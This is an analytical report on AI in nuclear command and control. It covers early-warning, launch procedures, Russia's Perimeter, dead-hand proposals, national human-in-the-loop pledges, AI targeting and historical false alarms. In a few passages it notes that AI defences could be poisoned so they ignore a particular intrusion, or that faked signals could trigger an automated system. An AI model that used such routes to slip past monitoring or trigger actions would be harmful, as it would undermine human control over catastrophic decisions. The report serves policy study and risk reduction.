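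Machines already encrypt and transmit the messages. The proposals for AI here are mostly about keeping the links open. Software could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than operators could. The Space Force is designing its next strategic communications satellites, due in the 2030s, so that AI can be added later. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk. If the software left a key official off the new route, authority would in effect pass to whoever was still connected, even though no one had chosen that.

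Crews who receive the message check it against codes in sealed packets they already hold. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must each confirm the order and act on it. Under a related practice, split knowledge, no one knows enough to complete a critical step alone. Silo crews also use a dual-key system. If an attack destroyed the ground control centres, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft could launch the silo missiles by radio, and the senior officer on board could direct nuclear operations under secret rules for handing down authority.

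Blair estimated that submarines would fire about fifteen minutes after the president's order, compared with about five minutes for missiles in silos. Nobody can recall or disable a missile in flight, although bombers can turn back.

The last barrier is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Most American nuclear weapons have one. The lock protects against a crew that has the weapon but no authority to use it. It would not stop a mistaken order from the president, which would come with valid codes. Unclassified sources do not describe how the modern versions work. Hays thinks AI might help detect tampering, but points out that designers made these locks to slow people down, while engineers usually tune AI systems for speed. Corrupted software close to the arming mechanism would also give an attacker a new way in.

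The weapons themselves have little autonomy. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House's National Security Council, imagines in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in thirty years a president might approve a broad option, such as destroying China's nuclear forces, and leave autonomous weapons already in the region to hit the individual targets. He says no American nuclear delivery system can do this now.

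### What is deployed and what is planned

Whether AI is already part of American NC3 depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where thirty officials, academics and other specialists discussed this question. The United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, for jobs such as combining early-warning data from several command centres. It is probably exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without anyone writing the rules. The participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT.

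A few months later, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, presumably meant newer kinds of AI, not the rule-based software that has been around since the Cold War. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes himself. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making. Hays quotes more of the testimony, including a mention of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture. The word "gap" suggests that the technology was not yet in place, but the testimony as a whole sounds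 like a statement of intent.

Cotton also promised that AI would stay subordinate to humans. Admiral Richard Correll succeeded him in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

Old equipment may have limited AI in NC3 more than policy has. NC3 includes more than 200 programmes, and the Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that much of the system was not modern enough to run current AI. The participants saw this as a chance to set rules before AI is added, since the government had no agreed method for judging proposals to add it. The least disputed uses are predicting when parts will fail, scheduling maintenance and running training simulations, where people would usually have time to notice and correct an error.

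Machine learning systems that analyse sensor data also need different tests from language models that summarise or recommend. A program that classifies infrared plumes has a narrow job with a right answer, so engineers can score it on thousands of recorded rocket launches and missile tests, measuring how often it misses a launch and how often it raises a false alarm. Detection of a large attack is harder to test because nobody has a recording of one and the program would have to learn from simulations, but the engineers would still know roughly what they were measuring.

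A language model that summarises intelligence or recommends a response often has no such answer key. If it writes that Moscow is probably bluffing, officers may learn whether it was right only after the crisis, or never. Shanahan judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and he wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but officers would still often have no answer key to check them against. He also thought that language models might influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3, through an analyst's draft that enters a briefing without a label saying AI was used.

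### The case for AI

People who want humans to keep the launch decision can still favor extensive use of AI in the systems around it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons who later worked on AI at the White House, told ChinaTalk that a rule of "no AI in NC3" would be "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI must stay out of the president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects it to be hugely beneficial for detection and early warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

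The first benefit would be fewer misread signals. Warning officers have to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data within minutes, possibly in the middle of the night. A well-tested program could compare a new signal with every launch on record, detect that a supposed missile is moving like debris, and flag when a radar that should have picked it up hasn't. It wouldn't get tired or frightened. If it cut the number of false alarms that reach a president, it would make nuclear war less likely without playing any part in the decision to launch.

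AI could also give the president more time. By Blair's figures, a 15-minute warning leaves the president seven minutes between the first assessment and the launch procedure. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have nine minutes, an increase of more than a quarter. Vaddi makes a similar point about a war already under way. He says AI could keep track of which targets other weapons have already destroyed, which he doubts people could do in real time.

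The third benefit is cyber defence. The Pentagon is replacing analogue equipment with digital networks, which hackers can attack in ways that did not work on the old systems. AI could monitor those networks continuously, isolate an intruder in seconds, and help verify that a message came from its apparent sender. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing such software for military networks in general.

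These are good arguments, and the one about cyber defence is probably the easiest to act on, because engineers can test the software against simulated attacks in peacetime. But the AI would itself be a target, and an attacker who tampered with its training data could make it ignore a particular intrusion.

The argument that AI would give leaders more time to decide is weaker. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. They also observed that governments can gain decision time without AI, and that nobody had compared those methods with using AI.

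Whether AI would help prevent misread signals depends largely on where the error comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Somebody had loaded a training tape into a live computer, and a realistic training tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a war. A person or program could recognise the mistake only by checking a source other than that data. An AI connected directly to each radar and satellite station might have done this, so the example does not rule out AI in early warning, but it does show that more processing of the same data would not have helped.

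### Russia's Perimeter

All of this assumes that a president is alive to give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, in case its leader was not. It went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it.

On Hoffman's account, the leadership first has to activate the system during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker then watches for evidence of nuclear explosions on home soil, from sensors that measure light, shock and radiation, and for the loss of contact with the military leadership in Moscow. If all three conditions hold, the crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these rockets fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners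 considered a version with no crew but rejected it.

At least in its original form, Perimeter therefore had a human in the loop. But a few duty officers who believe their government is dead are a weaker check than a president with advisers. The United States also had command rockets until 1991, but people would have launched them on orders, with no sensor network to prompt the launch.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he was killed. That removed much of the reason to launch on warning, and it is the best argument for any system of this sort. The argument depends on the system triggering retaliation only after bombs have gone off.

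In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not published how much of the system is now automatic or whether it uses modern AI.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In the August 2019 War on the Rocks essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact so much that a president might have no chance to respond. They proposed an automated, AI-based system, with responses decided in advance, that could detect an attack and direct US nuclear forces faster than people can.

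Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the decision to launch. He may not count this essay's proposal, because leaders would choose the responses beforehand. But a president who chooses a response in advance cannot know whether a later warning is false, so the system would have to make that judgement alone.

The proposal is also riskier than Perimeter in its original form. Perimeter responds only after explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A system designed for shrinking warning times may have to act before anything has exploded, using the same satellite and radar data that have produced false alarms. It would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to start a war between two other countries and could fake the right signals.

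It is also unclear whether the United States needs an automated chain of command. American missile submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, and the airborne command posts exist to send them the order if Washington is destroyed. If those submarines or radio links became vulnerable, fixing that weakness would be the more direct solution. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its interview with Vaddi and McGuire, the United States can do without an automated chain of command, but Russia needs one. This may be partly because Russia keeps fewer of its missiles safely at sea. Shanahan, who then led the effort to bring AI into the American military, said in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

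Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), two political scientists, make a newer argument for automation in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a country like Estonia, but would have less reason for doubt if the president had handed the response to a machine. The two tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025), with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the British public. The surveys described a Russian invasion of Estonia, and respondents found automated threats more credible.

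Answering a survey is very different from facing a real ultimatum, but the reasoning is worrying because it is sound, within its limits. A leader's threat becomes more believable when the leader has given up some of the power to call it off. If the machine then misreads the situation, or the enemy does not believe that it exists, this loss of control leads to a war that nobody chose. Schwartz and Horowitz called such systems extremely dangerous in the earlier paper, but a government under pressure might still be tempted to adopt one.

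### Britain, France and China

Each new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the captains of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and all communications have failed. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. One British submarine is always on patrol, normally at several days' notice to fire, so Britain has no need to launch on warning. The BBC reported in 2007 that British submarines had no permissive action links, which leaves the crew's discipline as the main safeguard against an unauthorised launch.

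In France the president alone can order a nuclear strike. France scrapped its silo missiles in 1996 and relies on submarines and aircraft, so it too can wait before ordering a strike. The codes and procedures for passing on the order are secret.

China used to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, it is now moving toward launch on warning, and its satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Outsiders know little about how the order to fire would then reach the crews, and even less about any use of AI in the process. The United States has to fit new programs onto equipment that is decades old. China is building its warning network now and could design it around modern software, but no public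 evidence shows whether it is doing so.

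## What do human-in-the-loop rules require in practice?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but none has specified which steps from warning to launch require a person. Nearly all published statements would let AI filter warning data and draft strike options, and some would let it transmit the order. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) compares the statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus" with no agreed definitions. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

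### "Informing and executing"

The most demanding wording is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a July 2022 working paper for an NPT conference. In it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because the promise was made in a working paper, it has political weight but no legal force. That October, the Biden administration used nearly the same phrase in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), but promised a human "in the loop" instead of human "control and involvement".

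"Executing" covers the steps after the president has decided, such as encoding, transmitting and checking the order, and turning the keys. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, from the first satellite detection to the briefing. Informing matters more for AI because most of the newer uses would fall under it. A government that promised only that a human would make the decision could automate all of the informing steps without breaking its promise.

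The word "critical" narrows this requirement. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups: research, situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Research and maintenance are probably not critical to informing a president, but early warning, which is part of situation monitoring, plainly is. Yet computers already filter the satellite data used for early warning, and nobody approves each flash they discard. If the rule required human authorisation for every such step, the United States was already breaking it when it was published. Officials presumably mean that a person reviews the result later, which is a much weaker requirement.

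According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted the usual definition of "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. Engineers can't use that definition to work out who has to approve what in a program that filters radar data, because the program never attacks anything.

### What Congress wrote, and what the Trump administration has promised

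In December 2024 Congress wrote a narrower rule into the annual defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it U.S. policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. The section lists three things to protect: how the weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. A positive action is presumably something a person has to do, such as turning a key. On that reading, a system that sent the order unless an officer objected would violate the policy.

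The section does not extend this requirement to informing the president. The online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* is therefore wrong to say that Congress enacted "this same language" as the executive branch's pledge, because Congress left out half of it. Congress also welcomed AI's potential to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, though it asked for care about security. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, interprets the policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning so long as humans keep the final authorisation. The section also uses "should not" rather than the stronger "shall not", and it sets no test, reporting duty or penalty.

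The Trump administration has mostly kept the broader promise. *Nuclear command and control* records that in October 2025 an American diplomat repeated the posture review's sentence almost word for word and reaffirmed the joint commitment with Britain and France. The same article quotes a senior defence official who told The Washington Post in February 2026 that Pentagon policy still required "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official also denied that the Pentagon was considering letting AI make that choice. Taken alone, the official's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI program could supply all the information behind that decision without violating the policy as described.

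In May, however, the administration's national report to the NPT conference restored "informing", so the February statement was probably just a loose answer to a reporter. But the May sentence leaves out "all actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. An optimist could take that to cover everything that informs the president, critical or not. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that it requires only one human somewhere in each stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon's policy chief has ruled out an update to the 2022 review, so a new review is unlikely to clear this up.

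### Russia, China and the others

Russia's report to the same conference promises decisive human involvement and judgment "in the field of nuclear weapons" and reserves the decision to use them for the president. *Messages from Moscow* (2026) describes this as a commitment its author had not seen Russia make before. It quotes a promise of strict "control" by the country's top leaders, while the Arms Control Association translates the same word as "oversight", possibly because the Russian *kontrol* can mean either. The difference matters because oversight may only require leaders to watch, whereas control requires them to act before anything happens.

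The original Perimeter system would probably satisfy the Russian wording, since the leadership has to activate it and a crew has to fire the command rockets. Russia could even argue that a version without a crew met the requirement, if it counted activation as the decisive human act.

In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI. It also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Russia's own word "decisive".

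France's report, submitted a year before the conference, refers to the 2022 joint promise. Britain had already promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly allows for AI in those systems.

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out everything that informs the decision or carries it out. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Responsibility alone is a weak safeguard, because a government can hold a commander responsible for an outcome the commander had little chance to prevent.

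India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" might cover putting forces on alert or moving warheads as well as firing them. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five states the treaty recognises, which do not include Pakistan, so Pakistan may have been advising others more than making a promise. But it endorsed a 2024 summit document that contains the broader phrase about informing and executing.

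Similarly worded rules may also cover different systems. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the American definition of NC3 includes situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces, while in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. They add that each country understands "human control" in its own way, and that some may equate it with a human on the loop.

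The table applies the wordings to three uses of AI: filtering warning data before officers see it, drafting strike options for a leader, and transmitting the leader's order. The table's entries are interpretations, and a government could defend others.

| Wording | Filter warning data | Draft strike options | Transmit an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-British-French paper, 2022, and French report | With human control, if "critical" | With human control, if "critical" | With human control |
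| US posture review, 2022 | With a human in the loop, if "critical" | With a human in the loop, if "critical" | With a human in the loop |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Only with positive human action |
| US report, 2026 | With a human in the loop | With a human in the loop | With a human in the loop |
| Russian report, 2026 | If human judgment stays "decisive" | If human judgment stays "decisive" | Probably |
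| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Yes | Yes | If weapons stay under human control |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Pakistani statement | If leaders' control stays "meaningful" | If leaders' control stays "meaningful" | Probably |

None of these wordings completely rules out any of the three uses. Machines already encrypt and carry launch orders, so the last column is less alarming than it looks. A program that could compose a valid order by itself would be far more dangerous. Only section 1638 specifically mentions validating messages.

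### Where the loop begins and ends

Many of the answers in the table depend on what counts as the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car. The same driver, doing exactly the same things, is on the loop if the process is only keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, because the software does that work.

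Whether a program that filters warning data complies also depends on how the loop is defined. If the loop runs from the satellite to the missile, the president's decision puts a human in it, so every program along the way complies. If it includes only the filter, the officer who watches the output is at most on the loop. A government that wanted to use such a program could choose the first definition and still be accurate.

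DiNapoli, an American army lawyer, also objects that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much a person has to contribute. An officer who clicks "confirm" after two seconds is as much in the loop as one who spends five minutes comparing radar and satellite tracks. He wants the Pentagon to replace the phrase, for AI used in targeting, with "meaningful human control", which people would build in during development as well as exercise during use. That would rightly shift attention to how much control people have, but Russia has already rejected the term for international agreements.

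### How the Pentagon regulates autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a more detailed rule for weapons in general. It issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does.

The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon acts by itself but has a human on the loop, meaning an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Pentagon may build all of these, so long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

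The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told a UN expert group in 2018 that no single level of human judgment suits every situation. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, then leave the weapon to find individual targets, so the human judgment might come hours before the weapon fires.

The directive's procedures are more definite than its standard. Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and from a similar panel before forces receive them. Engineers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions from the operator.

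Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, where waiting for human approval might take too long. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable AI measures in the fiscal 2026 defence act.

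The directive would do little to control AI in nuclear decisions. A missile that flies to coordinates people have chosen counts as semi-autonomous, and early-warning software is not a weapon. If such software gave a president a false warning of 200 incoming missiles, the error could start a war without involving any system that needed senior review. Still, the directive identifies officials who must sign off and tests that a system must pass, while the nuclear pledges identify neither.

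### Approval steps in AI-assisted targeting

The software that helps American forces choose targets is probably the closest working equivalent to AI decision support in nuclear command. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, with Shanahan as its first director, to have computers identify objects in drone video. The later Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, flags possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons.

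An analyst accepts or rejects what the software has flagged. Targeting staff then check the location and the danger to civilians, and a commander with the authority to strike approves or refuses. This process meets the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in 2024 that a human checks the result of every step that involves AI.

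Bloomberg also reported that one Army targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The officer has the same authority as before but less time to notice errors, such as a water truck identified as a missile launcher. The approval step also doesn't catch mistakes that never appear on the screen, such as a target the software failed to flag.

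Directive 3000.09 regulates weapons but not the software used to add targets to a strike list. DiNapoli calls the lack of rules for AI in target development a regulatory gap. The same gap would exist for software that drafted nuclear strike options.

Some officials have doubted that humans can stay in the loop for every decision. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the commander of NORAD, told the Senate that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to act fast enough. He was speaking about military decision chains in general, and he still wanted people to make the key ethical decisions. But NORAD's work includes missile warning, where the pressure for speed is strongest. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

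### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon made its February 2026 statement on nuclear weapons during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The company faced a Pentagon deadline over its AI safeguards, according to a CNN report cited by the Federation of American Scientists. The Washington Post article that carried the statement described how a hypothetical nuclear attack had escalated the dispute, according to its headline as cited in *Nuclear command and control*.

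A company that limits how the military may use its models adds a restriction that does not depend on the armed forces policing themselves. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable suggested that AI companies voluntarily refuse to let their systems have nuclear launch authority. This would be useful, but governments already disavow giving AI that authority, and they could turn to another supplier or train their own model. Companies could add more by also refusing to supply systems that summarise warnings or recommend strikes, though governments would be most likely to object to that refusal.

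### Time, data and the right to refuse

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control give a false sense of security because they don't limit the chance of an accidental launch. They propose estimating that chance by tracing each possible error through the safeguards that might stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Backup systems fail to correct the error 1% of the time, and when they do, the people in the chain fail to catch it 10% of the time. The chance of an accidental launch from this cause is then 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher than Saltini and Pan's example limit of 1 in 10 million.

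If people failed to catch the error half the time, the risk would be five times higher, yet the system would have a human in the loop in both cases. Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation, and Saltini and Pan accept that it may be infeasible. But the human failure rate depends on how much time people have, what they can see and whether they can say no, and the published commitments don't specify any of these conditions.

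The joint paper and the posture review both promise leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do, but neither gives a number. The U.S. Department of Defense expected time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and wrote that the United States does not rely on launching while under attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* responds that the president could still have only ten minutes to decide. A required minimum delay between a machine's warning and any request for a decision would be more useful than the word "sufficient", because officers could practise it and time it.

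The commitments also don't give anyone the right to see the raw data. If an officer receives only a message that an attack is 94% likely, she can accept or reject it, but she can't find out that the satellites detected missiles and the radars did not. To benefit from dual phenomenology, officers would need the separate readings and enough training and time to make sense of them.

The authority to refuse is just as unclear. American launch crews check that an order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. Earlier in the sequence, an officer who distrusts a computer's warning might be able to hold it back, or might have to pass it on with her doubts attached. The software could also send the warning up automatically if she did not respond within thirty seconds. Section 1638 would not forbid that, since it requires positive human action only in executing the president's decision. The posture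 review's wording might forbid it, but only if the Pentagon counted sending the warning as a "critical" action.

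## Does a person in the loop catch a machine's mistakes?

In the best-documented false alarms of the Cold War, people caught the mistake. They could usually compare the alarm with sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer, and they had at least a few minutes to do so. People without those advantages have sometimes acted on a machine's mistake, with fatal results.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

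On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers recognised the error in a memo now declassified as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. But some sensors also sent data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within 60 seconds that working satellites and radars had detected nothing. Senior officers declared the alarm false in less than six minutes, or about eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

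By then at least ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without the president, the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) argues that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the next month, and officers might have found the same warning easier to believe then.

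At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles, according to the investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Within two minutes SAC had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution it took even when the data were ambiguous. Brown's memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the later readings: 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen after six minutes, 200 on the Pentagon's after twelve, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

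The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff never saw the false numbers and couldn't tell what the other posts were seeing.

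Hart and Goldwater found that every command post disbelieved the display within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. In 1979, the screens showed a coherent attack, so only the lack of sensor detections would have helped reveal the error.

Even with all three clues, the alarm lasted 32 minutes. NORAD kept reporting that there was no attack, yet the Pentagon's duty officer convened one conference and then a more senior one, which prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The senators accepted that the officer called the second conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructs the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), considers this explanation far too generous. He thinks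 the operators were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display, and he concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little.

The events of 6 June support him. The false missiles reappeared despite a software fix meant to catch them, and SAC sent its crews to the bombers again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the display, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

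Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had no sensor data and came close to passing a false alarm to the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He could check the report only by waiting for another call, and he was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and both the hour and the numbers fit 3 June 1980 better.

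### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Other operators told him they had seen no missiles, but they were a support service, and his instructions were to go by the computer. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because they would detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact.

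According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided in less than five minutes to report a malfunction, then had to wait until 23 minutes had passed to be sure that no warheads were coming. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He had learned to expect a massive attack, and he didn't think anyone would start a war with five missiles. The alert had also passed nearly thirty levels of checks, which seemed suspiciously clean to him. And he knew the system had flaws, since his main job was fine-tuning its software, which had gone into service before it was ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana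 were exactly in line that night, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight that looked like the glare of rocket engines.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world single-handed is probably wrong. The computer had already alerted the general staff automatically, and several layers of command above Petrov could have recognised the alarm as false. His best reason for doubting it, the small size of the apparent attack, also depended on luck. If the sun had lit up hundreds of clouds, the size of the apparent attack would have made the alarm more credible, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

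Counting a six-second glitch on 28 May 1980, people caught all five false alarms, which is a good record but a small sample. If people missed 45% of such alarms, they would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty, and three of these five came from the same chip. Officers' everyday work is better evidence of their skill. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections in eighteen months that might have threatened North America, and only a handful led to a threat assessment conference. But most of the 147 began with sensors detecting something real, such as a test launch, so they reveal little about how people respond when a computer reports an attack that isn't happening.

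### When people went along with the machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system's automated tracking contributed, as did the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crews were there to catch such errors, but a crew that thinks a missile is diving at its own radar has little time to seek a second opinion and may reasonably fear that waiting for one is dangerous.

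The opposite mistake, overriding a machine that is right, can kill more people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, meaning that people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment.

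Recent wars have raised the worry that people approve a machine's targets too quickly to judge them. Early press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, people were still making real decisions, though permissive ones. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven targeting software to inform commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces strike thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

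These figures don't measure how well people reviewed the targets. A reviewer may approve quickly because nearly every suggestion is sound. The useful measure would be the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers rejected, but no military has published it.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Each person identified aircraft, got advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. People also relied more on an aid, human or AI, when the researchers described it as highly competent. Users of a new AI system for nuclear warning would presumably be told that it is highly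 competent, and many of the first users would know a little about AI.

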